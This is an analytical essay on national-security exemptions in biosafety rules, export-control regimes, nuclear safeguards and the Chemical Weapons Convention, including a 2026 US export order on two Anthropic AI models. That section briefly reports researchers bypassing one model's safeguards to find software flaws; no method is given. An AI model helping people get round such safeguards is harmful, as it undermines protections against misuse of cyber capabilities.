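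*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about 40 projects stopped, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists found it odd to stop tuberculosis work, since the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and arrived more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that aims at, achieves or seriously risks one of seven results and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven results closely match those on the 2012 list, but they can now lead to a ban on work with any germ, whereas in 2012 they led only to a review of work with 15 germs and toxins.

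The policy has no general exemption for defence. It applies to every federal agency that conducts, funds or supports life sciences research, and to scientists at federal laboratories, including contractor-run ones. Unlike the 2012 policy, it does not exclude classified projects. On paper, it covers more military work than any of the earlier rules.

It does offer a faster review for research that is "critical to national security". This resembles the 2014 waiver but does a different job:

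| | 2014 pause | 2025 order | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of exit | Written waiver | Exception to the suspension | Expedited review |
| Who uses it | Head of the funding agency | Agency head, who must report to the White House | Agency head, after consulting two White House officials |
| Permitted grounds | Urgent need for public health or national security | None specified | Benefits exceed risks, and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security |
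| Result | The paused experiment can go ahead | The suspended experiment can go ahead | A review board gives its advice within 30 days instead of about 90 |

The review covers "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning projects that might produce one of the seven results. A board of officials and outside experts checks that the project, including any design changes, stays outside the ban. If it does not, the policy gives nobody the power to fund it, even for national security. In 2014, by contrast, an agency head could approve an experiment that the pause had stopped. The new exemption is narrower in principle, and at least two White House officials will know of any request to use it.

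### Where officials still have discretion

The 2026 policy's definition of dangerous research leaves officials a lot of discretion. It does not prohibit developing medical defences against biological weapons, and a footnote directs officials to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. If the Pentagon revived Jefferson, its plan to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax, one official could reasonably call the project banned because making a vaccine less effective is one of the seven forbidden results. Another could reasonably permit it without a waiver, because testing the vaccine against such a strain is part of developing a defence.

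Lipsitch said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, largely for this reason. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected to the broad definitions. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful work. A vague definition may lead a university to avoid a harmless experiment, because a mistake could cost it up to five years of federal funding. A defence agency that interprets the same definition for its own laboratories has less reason to fear a penalty.

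The board only makes recommendations, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The board must include people with expertise in biodefence and national security, and must give defence and intelligence agencies a chance to supply information. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But the board will review projects from the same agencies that set it up, so its independence will depend on who they appoint.

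The board must publish its recommendations every year, but it has to leave out confidential business information and anything that might compromise national security, so readers won't know whether the board approved any secret projects. The funding agencies' annual reports go to White House officials, and the policy does not require anyone to publish them.

Private research is the largest gap. An institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must report any dangerous research it does, even if others pay for it, but a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The 2025 order called for a strategy on private research, and a proposal for any legislation it needed, within 180 days. Nearly fifteen months later, the new policy said that a working group would explore the question and that stopping all such research would require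 legislation. Purely computational work, such as designing a germ with software, is also permitted unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

Much depends on how agencies apply the policy. They had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance for research institutions, and they have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance suited to their own "mission and authorities". The White House must approve the plans. As of early December, no agency appears to have published its guidance. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* said that work the agency had already paused would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. The 2025 order remains in force for now, so its exception, which specifies no grounds, is probably still available.

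### Did exempt work grow, and did agencies need the exemption?

The public record does not show defence research growing under these exemptions. The known waivers in 2014 allowed health projects to continue but did not move them to the military. The surge in biodefence spending after 2001 began years before the pause, so the waiver did not cause it. Shea warned in 2014 that researchers might leave the field or that the work might move to countries with weaker rules, but neither would shift research into the defence sector.

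But the absence of evidence means little for classified work. The figures collected under the 2012 policy cover only unclassified projects, and the 2026 policy allows the board to withhold information on classified ones. The public figures would be the same even if a defence agency had doubled its classified gain-of-function research since 2012.

The case that agencies needed the waiver is also weak, at least for defence. No agency is publicly known to have refused a pause without one, and all of them answered to the White House, which imposed the pause. They did have some influence, because the 2014 announcement required consultation with them before anyone added more germs to the pause. The health exception probably mattered more, because with MERS spreading, a pause that also stopped the search for treatments would have been hard to defend for three years.

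The 2026 policy is some evidence that a government can adopt a stricter rule without a national security waiver. The evidence is not yet strong, because defence agencies may have accepted the ban expecting that they could classify their projects as outside it. Any guidance they publish should make this clearer.

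## Whose weapons programmes do dual-use export controls leave alone?

Export controls leave alone the weapons programmes of the countries that impose them, because a weapon that a country builds and keeps is not an export. If American officials decide that a machine tool is too dangerous to sell to a foreign army, the American army can still buy it. Export controls therefore need no special clause or definition to exempt defence work at home, as the bans on nuclear tests and germ weapons did.

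Governments that supply sensitive goods coordinate these controls through informal groups, usually called regimes. The members agree on a list of goods, and each government licenses exports under its own law.

| Regime | What it restricts | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Western sales of arms and advanced technology to communist countries | Exceptions for single sales, if every member agreed |
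| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Sales of nuclear material and equipment | Lighter conditions for the five recognised nuclear powers, and since 2008 for India |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | Sales of long-range missiles, large drones and their parts | Each government decides how to apply the guidelines |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Sales of conventional arms and dual-use goods | Each government decides on its own sales |

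### From a veto to national discretion

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, eventually had 17 members, comprising most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland had to ask the others, and any of them could block the sale, though they seldom did. During much of the 1970s the United States, which pressed hardest for strict lists, also asked for the most exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped supporting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the members made sales to China easier because China had become a useful counterweight to Moscow.

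The committee closed in 1994, when its main target no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start and gave up the veto over individual sales. Its founding document leaves each decision to "national discretion" and states that the arrangement will not interfere with a state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. Members tell one another about certain sales and refusals. If one government refuses a sensitive sale and another then approves essentially the same sale, the second must report the approval but can let the sale go ahead.

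Changes to the control lists still require consensus, and Russia has blocked many additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several Western governments responded by adding matching controls on quantum computers and chip-making tools to their own laws. They could do so quickly because members had always been free to set their own controls under the arrangement.

### When is a drone a missile?

The Missile Technology Control Regime began with seven Western governments and now has 35 members. Its strictest rule covers any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to such exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. The regime does not limit how many of these systems members build for themselves. Some transfers between members also continue.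 Britain's nuclear deterrent, for example, depends on American Trident missiles with a range of thousands of kilometres.

The drafters were thinking mainly of ballistic and cruise missiles, but the definition also covered large drones such as the American Reaper. China is not a member and sold armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments that could not get American ones. The United States proposed looser treatment for slower drones but could not get the other members to agree. In July 2020 it announced on its own that it would treat some large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as part of the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review exports of large drones case by case, much as it does exports of crewed military aircraft.

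This has a decent technical justification. A Reaper flies and lands like a slow aeroplane, and members freely sell fighter jets that could deliver a nuclear weapon more effectively. But the United States was reinterpreting a shared rule after failing to change it, and any other member could do the same for a product it wanted to sell. The text of the guidelines stayed the same, so a count of broken rules would miss the change.

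### A licence-free zone for three allies

AUKUS, the 2021 defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, led to a large exemption from American arms export rules. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to trade most military goods and know-how without individual licences, though technologies on an exclusion list still need them.

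Congress made the exemption conditional on Australia and Britain having export controls comparable to American ones. Australia therefore passed a law in 2024 that made it an offence, with exceptions, to give certain foreigners in Australia controlled technology without a permit. Some Australian researchers worried about how the law would affect their work with colleagues from other countries. The exemption thus loosened controls on trade among the three allies while tightening them for outsiders.

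### The waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion. Since 1992 its guidelines have required any buyer outside the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, meaning inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all its nuclear activities. India had a weapons programme and would not accept this condition. According to NTI, India was cut off from nuclear trade for 34 years.

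President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in 2005 to end this isolation. India would divide its nuclear plants into civilian and military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs paper *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) sets out the division and calls the choice of sites "solely an Indian determination". India decided mainly by whether inspection would harm national security. It also left any plant inside a larger strategic complex off the civilian list, even if the plant itself did no weapons work.

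| Reactors | Number | Open to inspectors under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Already under inspection | 4 | Yes |
| Under construction by Russia, with inspection already planned | 2 | Yes |
| Indian-built power reactors newly offered | 8 | Yes, in stages until 2014 |
| Indian-built power reactors held back | 8 | No |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use | 2 | No |

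The United States then needed the suppliers' consent. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, complained that Washington strong-armed six governments that had openly objected. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the American-drafted exemption by consensus on 6 September. The exemption lets them sell to India's inspected civilian plants, which the group's guidelines would otherwise forbid. In return, India repeated several promises, including one to continue its halt to nuclear tests.

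Supporters could point out that India had agreed to more inspection, which it was not obliged to do because it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the Indian government's figures, the share of its non-breeder power capacity under inspection would rise from 19 to 65 percent by 2014. India also promised to admit inspectors permanently to all future civilian power reactors, though it alone would decide which ones were civilian.

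The 65 percent overstates what the deal added. About 39 percent of the planned capacity would have been under inspection without it, once the two Russian reactors, of about 1,000 megawatts each, were running. The eight newly offered reactors added the other 26 percentage points. As the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* pointed out, another eight reactors stayed outside inspection and could contribute to the weapons programme.

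### Did imported fuel free Indian uranium for bombs?

India mined little uranium, and by 2008 a fuel shortage was forcing its reactors to run well below capacity. Inspectors can make sure that imported uranium does not go into weapons, but they cannot stop India from burning it in inspected reactors and using its own uranium elsewhere, including in weapons.

An Indian reactor of 220 megawatts uses about 30 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so imports for the eight newly inspected reactors would free about 240 tonnes of domestic uranium a year. A reactor run to make weapons-grade plutonium yields a little under a kilogram from each tonne. If India put all the freed uranium to that use, it could make roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 40 bombs at 5 kilograms each.

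That is an upper limit, and probably far above the actual amount. Most of the freed uranium would have gone first to the eight uninspected power reactors, which needed more than 300 tonnes a year to generate electricity, about as much as India then mined. India's main plutonium production reactor needed only around 25 tonnes a year, which the government could have found in any shortage if it was willing to lose some electricity. The existing weapons programme therefore did not depend on the imports, but they removed the trade-off between electricity and a much larger programme.

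According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, India had 60 to 70 warheads at the start of 2009 and about 180 at the start of 2025. Pakistan, which received no waiver, went from about 60 to about 170. This makes it hard to blame the waiver for the growth of India's arsenal, but warhead estimates depend on guesses about which plutonium India uses. In *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, Ahmed (2017) objects that most estimates count only weapons-grade material. He describes a third category between civilian and military, consisting of civilian plants that no one inspects. It included about five tonnes of separated plutonium from power reactors, which India called a strategic reserve. That plutonium is less convenient for weapons than weapons-grade material but still usable, and by the IAEA's working figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, it would be enough for about 600 bombs.

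India wanted the reserve as fuel for its breeder reactors, and Ahmed presents no proof that any of it went into bombs. But he quotes Anil Kakodkar, who ran India's Department of Atomic Energy, saying that the breeder programme had to stay off the civilian list partly to maintain "the minimum credible deterrent". That statement, from the official in charge, gives other governments good reason to count the programme as military even though it also has a civilian purpose.

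The deal also softened the penalty for breaking its terms. To protect power stations from political quarrels, Washington promised to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel and to look for other friendly suppliers if supplies stopped. But the threat of losing fuel was also the main thing that might deter India from another test.

The suppliers' group had restrained exports for decades without the exemption, which gave up part of that restraint in exchange for inspections of eight reactors and some promises. India has so far kept its promise not to test, but it had already observed its own moratorium since 1998. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". That looks too strong given the evidence since, though China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which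 did not meet the suppliers' conditions either. China argued that an older agreement covered the sale. That argument would have been harder to make if the group had not just waived its rule for India, Pakistan's rival.

### An export order for two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied this kind of control to AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, and was on sale to the public.

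The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everybody.

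Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

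The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The department often issues such orders as private letters telling a company that it needs a licence, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

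American agencies lost access to the models because Anthropic had switched them off for all users, though the order did not bar the agencies from using them. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency, which does electronic spying and protects government networks, could no longer use Mythos 5. The agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. A restraint aimed at foreign militaries thus briefly interrupted the government's own security work, which export controls rarely do. A machine tool already in an American arsenal stays there when exports stop, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer at once.

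Washington restored its own access first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies. Allied governments that had been using the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems still had to wait for access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick could change the list at any time.

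The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks with the government about when to restore Mythos 5 to the wider group of partners, including foreign ones. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised American officials early access to future models and computing power for testing them. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane complains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm had represented a customer that sued over the order and dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on whether the department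 had the power it used.

A week before the order, the administration had told its national security agencies to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington then forced Anthropic to do this to allied governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

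A later rule on AI chips spares American users more deliberately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need that licence if the required reports are filed.

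### Lasting rules and resentful outsiders

Exempting their members' weapons probably helped these regimes last, but the negotiating record is weaker evidence here than it was for the 1963 test ban. No government is known to have rejected a version that limited its own arsenal, and no such version seems to have been proposed. Still, it is hard to imagine Britain, France and the United States giving up long-range missiles in 1987 to keep them from Iraq.

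By contrast, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Washington and Moscow signed that same year limited their own weapons. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. Members gave up no missiles under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which still exists. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since shallow promises are easier to keep. The regime did affect some non-members. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing the Condor II missile in the 1980s, but the project collapsed after Western governments cut off parts and pressed Argentina to stop. North Korea, Iran and Pakistan built long-range missiles anyway, partly by trading with one another.

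The regimes lost goodwill among the countries they restricted. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the waiver for India as the end of a "technology denial regime". China made a similar complaint at the United Nations in 2021, when the General Assembly passed China's resolution on access to technology for peaceful uses despite opposition from most Western governments.

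Despite this resentment, India matched its export rules to the guidelines of the nuclear and missile groups while it belonged to neither. It joined the missile regime in 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017. It has also been trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China has blocked its entry. India seems to have objected more to being excluded than to the principle that members may arm themselves while denying weapons technology to others.

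Pakistan was offered no such deal, and its reaction did more damage. Governments have long discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Unlike export controls, it would restrict the nuclear powers' own programmes. Pakistan has blocked the negotiations since 2009, and Ahmed reports that it uses India's uninspected plants as a justification. It had other reasons, chiefly that a halt to new production would lock in India's larger stocks.

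## Can a military exemption be capped and inspected?

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear work. They may still fuel a submarine with enriched uranium and keep inspectors away from it, because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows some military work, even with nerve agents such as sarin, but it limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, and inspectors check compliance.

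### How a country withdraws submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspection only of "peaceful nuclear activities". Some countries without nuclear weapons asked for this wording because they wanted the option of nuclear-powered submarines, according to Carlson (2021), in *IAEA Safeguards, the Naval “Loophole” and the AUKUS Proposal*. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, names Italy and Germany as the main ones, and says they then helped to get a matching clause into the model inspection agreement. That clause is paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), and it sets out a procedure:

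1. The country tells the IAEA what it plans. It confirms that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that none of it will go into weapons while inspection is suspended.
2. The country and the IAEA make an arrangement that states, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances inspection stops.
3. The country keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports.
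4. Inspection starts again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency must give it "as promptly as possible", and may not demand classified knowledge of the military activity or pass judgment on it. The clause does not limit how much uranium a country may withdraw from safeguards, or how highly enriched it may be.

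The suspension protects naval secrets. Carlson, who once ran Australia's safeguards office, lists these secrets as the design of the reactor and its fuel, the size of the fuel load, the range between refuellings and the submarine's movements. This is the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The drafting committee made the procedure easy to use. The IAEA's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors approve each arrangement. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the committee objected, partly because the treaty did not ban such military uses and governments wanted quick decisions. But the committee worried about creating a loophole for making bombs. Carlson reports that it meant the suspension of inspections to be as narrow as possible, so plants that enrich uranium or make it into submarine fuel stay under inspection.

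Italy and West Germany joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and neither has built a nuclear submarine. Italy had several other complaints about the treaty and might have signed without the exemption, so the treaty is weaker evidence than the 1963 test ban that exemptions make agreements possible.

### Decades without a user

Paragraph 14 went unused mainly because nuclear submarines are very expensive and hard to build. Only Canada came close to using it. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2017), a history of the clause by a former IAEA lawyer, describes Canada's plan in the late 1980s to send its own uranium to a nuclear-armed country, which would enrich it, build it into a reactor and send it back.

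Canada and the IAEA had to settle when inspection would stop. One Canadian option was to withdraw the uranium from inspection before it left Canada, years before any submarine used it. IAEA officials wanted to suspend inspection only after the finished fuel came back and they had counted it. However, Canada was also considering a direct transfer between the two armed forces, which would bypass paragraph 14. To prevent that, the officials agreed to offer early withdrawal as a second-best choice. Canada then dropped the project. The episode suggests that a procedure constrains a government much less if the government can credibly threaten to bypass it.

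Australia had asked about the clause even earlier, in 1978. As a seller of uranium, it wanted confirmation that any military withdrawal would come before the Board. The director general answered that his staff must report every case and that the Board would then take "the appropriate action".

### Two very different submarines

In September 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire at least eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS. Brazil, which has been working on its own nuclear-powered submarine for decades, opened talks with the IAEA that December.

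| | Australia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapon-grade uranium, about 93 percent enriched or more | Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent |
| Who makes the fuel | The United States or Britain | Brazil |
| Refuelling | None for about 33 years | At least three times |
| Legal basis | Article 14 of its agreement, copied from paragraph 14 | Article 13 of a joint agreement with Argentina, which provides for "special procedures" |

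Brazil and Argentina asked for different wording because they had promised each other to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and had declared that propulsion, even of a submarine, counts as peaceful. On that view, normal inspection could have covered the fuel. Carlson regrets that their agreement with the IAEA instead contains a provision similar to paragraph 14.

Australia's fuel is the more dangerous of the two because it is weapon-grade uranium, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of that as enough for one bomb. Rauf, a former IAEA official, wrote in November 2025 that the AUKUS transfer would involve tens of thousands of kilograms. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (Rauf, 2026) gives several thousand kilograms for Australia, Brazil and South Korea together, some of it low-enriched. The lower figure seems more plausible,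 but it could still include enough weapon-grade uranium for a hundred bombs.

That fuel would be difficult to reach, though. The reactors will arrive as welded units, and the shipyard will build the hull over them without refuelling hatches. Carlson points out that Australia would have to cut a submarine open and spend months rebuilding it, which outsiders would probably notice. Australia would then need a chemical plant to recover uranium from the used fuel. It has promised not to build one, and not to enrich uranium or make reactor fuel. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises.

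Brazil's submarine fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but Brazil has an enrichment plant, which inspectors visit under some restrictions. Carlson thinks such plants are the greater danger, because a government could use submarines as a reason to build one and later divert its output. By that reasoning, Brazil is the harder case to verify, although most of the diplomatic dispute has been about Australia.

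### The quarrel in Vienna

The AUKUS partners say they are using the rules as written. Their latest full statement, the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), argues that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment if they are not for weapons. It also defends any country's right to negotiate inspection terms with the IAEA in confidence. In an earlier statement, *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, rejected a single model for every country, arguing that their programmes differ too much.

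Darwish (2024) supports them from outside in *Charting the Course*, arguing that the treaty contains a "purposeful omission", not a loophole. That is a fair reading of the history, but it does not show how large the omission should be now that somebody wants to use it.

China set out its objections in a summary of a workshop it hosted, which the IAEA circulated to its members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025). No nuclear power has ever given weapon-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons for this purpose, and nobody has applied paragraph 14 before. China therefore wants all members to help decide what the clause means, perhaps through a working group of the Board. The summary also records a complaint about the IAEA's glossary. The older text said an arrangement would go to the Board "for prior approval", while the 2022 edition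 says only that the IAEA will report it.

China has an obvious interest in delay, since many observers see the submarines as a response to its own navy. As a recognised nuclear power, it also does not have to submit its own submarine fuel to inspection. But one good question from its workshops is whether the supplier will let inspectors verify the amount and quality of the uranium before it goes into the reactor. Paragraph 14 only requires the country to keep the IAEA informed. Rauf believes the IAEA already has the authority to verify the figures, and the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reported that verification before the suspension begins was under discussion.

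Independent critics worry more about the precedent than about Australia. Rauf complains that the Board has debated the subject for more than four years without learning how the exemption would work in practice. He proposes that all interested governments first agree on general principles in an open forum, and that each country then settle its secret details with the IAEA in private. This seems better than either side's answer, because general principles need not reveal anything about a reactor. It may come too late, since the private talks are well advanced. Some people at China's workshop also feared that an open forum would become political.

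Inspectors have several ways to check fuel they are not allowed to see. Carlson suggests shrouding the fuel while they measure its mass and uranium content, sealing the access points, and using neutron detectors in port to confirm that the core is still there. Inspectors can also take some reassurance from a submarine being at sea, since its reactor is presumably running. Carlson also says that governments cannot call information secret just because it concerns the military.

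The talks continued through 2026. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported on 11 June that IAEA officials had visited in March for further discussions and that inspectors had taken environmental samples at relevant sites. By 10 September, Australia and the IAEA had still not agreed on an arrangement. Once they do, the director general will send it to the Board for "appropriate action", an undefined phrase that dates from the answer Australia received in 1978.

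The IAEA has more leverage over Australia than it had over Canada. An agreement among the AUKUS partners, in force since January 2025, forbids any transfer of nuclear material until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, as the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, explained to other governments. The first submarines are due in the early 2030s, so the IAEA has time to insist on good terms.

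On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that a third country, South Korea, would build nuclear submarines in Philadelphia. In 2004 the IAEA found that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it, so other governments may want stricter terms for South Korea than they would accept for Australia.

### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans all chemical weapons but permits toxic chemicals for "protective purposes", because armies need small amounts of real agents to test masks, detectors and antidotes. The strictest rules apply to the chemicals on Schedule 1, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and the Novichok nerve agents, which have hardly any civilian use.

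Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes combined, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may produce them in a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel can exceed 100 litres and the larger vessels together cannot exceed 500. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and medical and research laboratories may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. These civilian laboratories do not have to declare anything if they make less than 100 grams a year, but this exemption does not cover protective work.

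Each year, countries report what their declared facilities made, used and stored, and what they plan to make next. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the figures on site. Countries may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, normally after giving the OPCW 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

The one-tonne cap works because defence requires far less chemical agent than war. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States declared about 28,000. One tonne is enough to test equipment but would not sustain a military campaign. It is still far more than a terrorist attack requires. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin.

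An inspector who finds two tonnes has found a violation of the one-tonne cap without having to prove what anyone intended. A country must still be able to justify the purpose of any smaller amount it keeps. A similar cap would be less useful for germs, which can multiply from a single vial, and the protective exemption in the Biological Weapons Convention has neither a cap nor inspectors.

The United States at first wanted a much larger exemption. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed keeping 2 percent of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Other governments objected that this would entitle some members to keep chemical weapons while everyone else gave theirs up. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, and the United States went on to accept the treaty without this exemption.

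### Letting inspectors in while hiding the secrets

Routine visits cover only declared sites, but the treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to search any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The country being inspected has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so a country with only a few allies on the council cannot block it.

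The United States had proposed searches "anywhere, anytime" in 1984, then began to worry about its own secret sites. British officials rehearsed inspections at military bases in the late 1980s to find out what they could hide without making the visit pointless. The result was managed access, a set of permitted precautions:

- Staff may lock away papers, switch off computers and cover sensitive equipment.
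- Chemical analysis may be limited to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present.
- In a complex with many buildings, inspectors may have to choose a sample of them at random.
- In exceptional cases, only one or a few inspectors may enter a particular room.

If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. For example, it might lift one corner of a cover to show that the object underneath is too small to be a chemical bomb. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they enter the site, which gives the host time to prepare, though they can watch the exits in the meantime. A host may be able to hide a document in a few hours, but removing every trace of a nerve agent from a production line is much harder.

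Managed access answers much the same objection that kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union in 1963. But no government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access remains untested in a real dispute. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the other side would request one in retaliation. The United States also weakened the rule at home with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, which amounts to a waiver that the treaty does not contain.

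By July 2023 members had nonetheless destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, under inspection. That is deep cooperation by Downs and colleagues' standard. Some violations still came to light. Syria joined in 2013, gave the OPCW an incomplete declaration and used chemical weapons again. In 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in England with a Novichok agent. Britain blamed Russia, which had declared its stocks destroyed the year before. The one-tonne allowance does not seem to have provided cover in either case, as the governments concerned had not told inspectors the truth.

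### The police exemption

The convention also permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police forces all over the world use tear gas, and few governments seem likely to give it up. This exemption has no limit on quantity. Countries must name the riot control agents they hold, but not how much they have, and inspectors don't check their stocks.

The wording also left it unclear whether police could use anything stronger than tear gas. On 23 October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas through the ventilation and stormed the building. Around 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Doctors had not been told what the gas was, and many victims choked while unconscious. Russia's health minister later said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful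 opioid, and British scientists found traces of two fentanyl-like drugs in samples from survivors.

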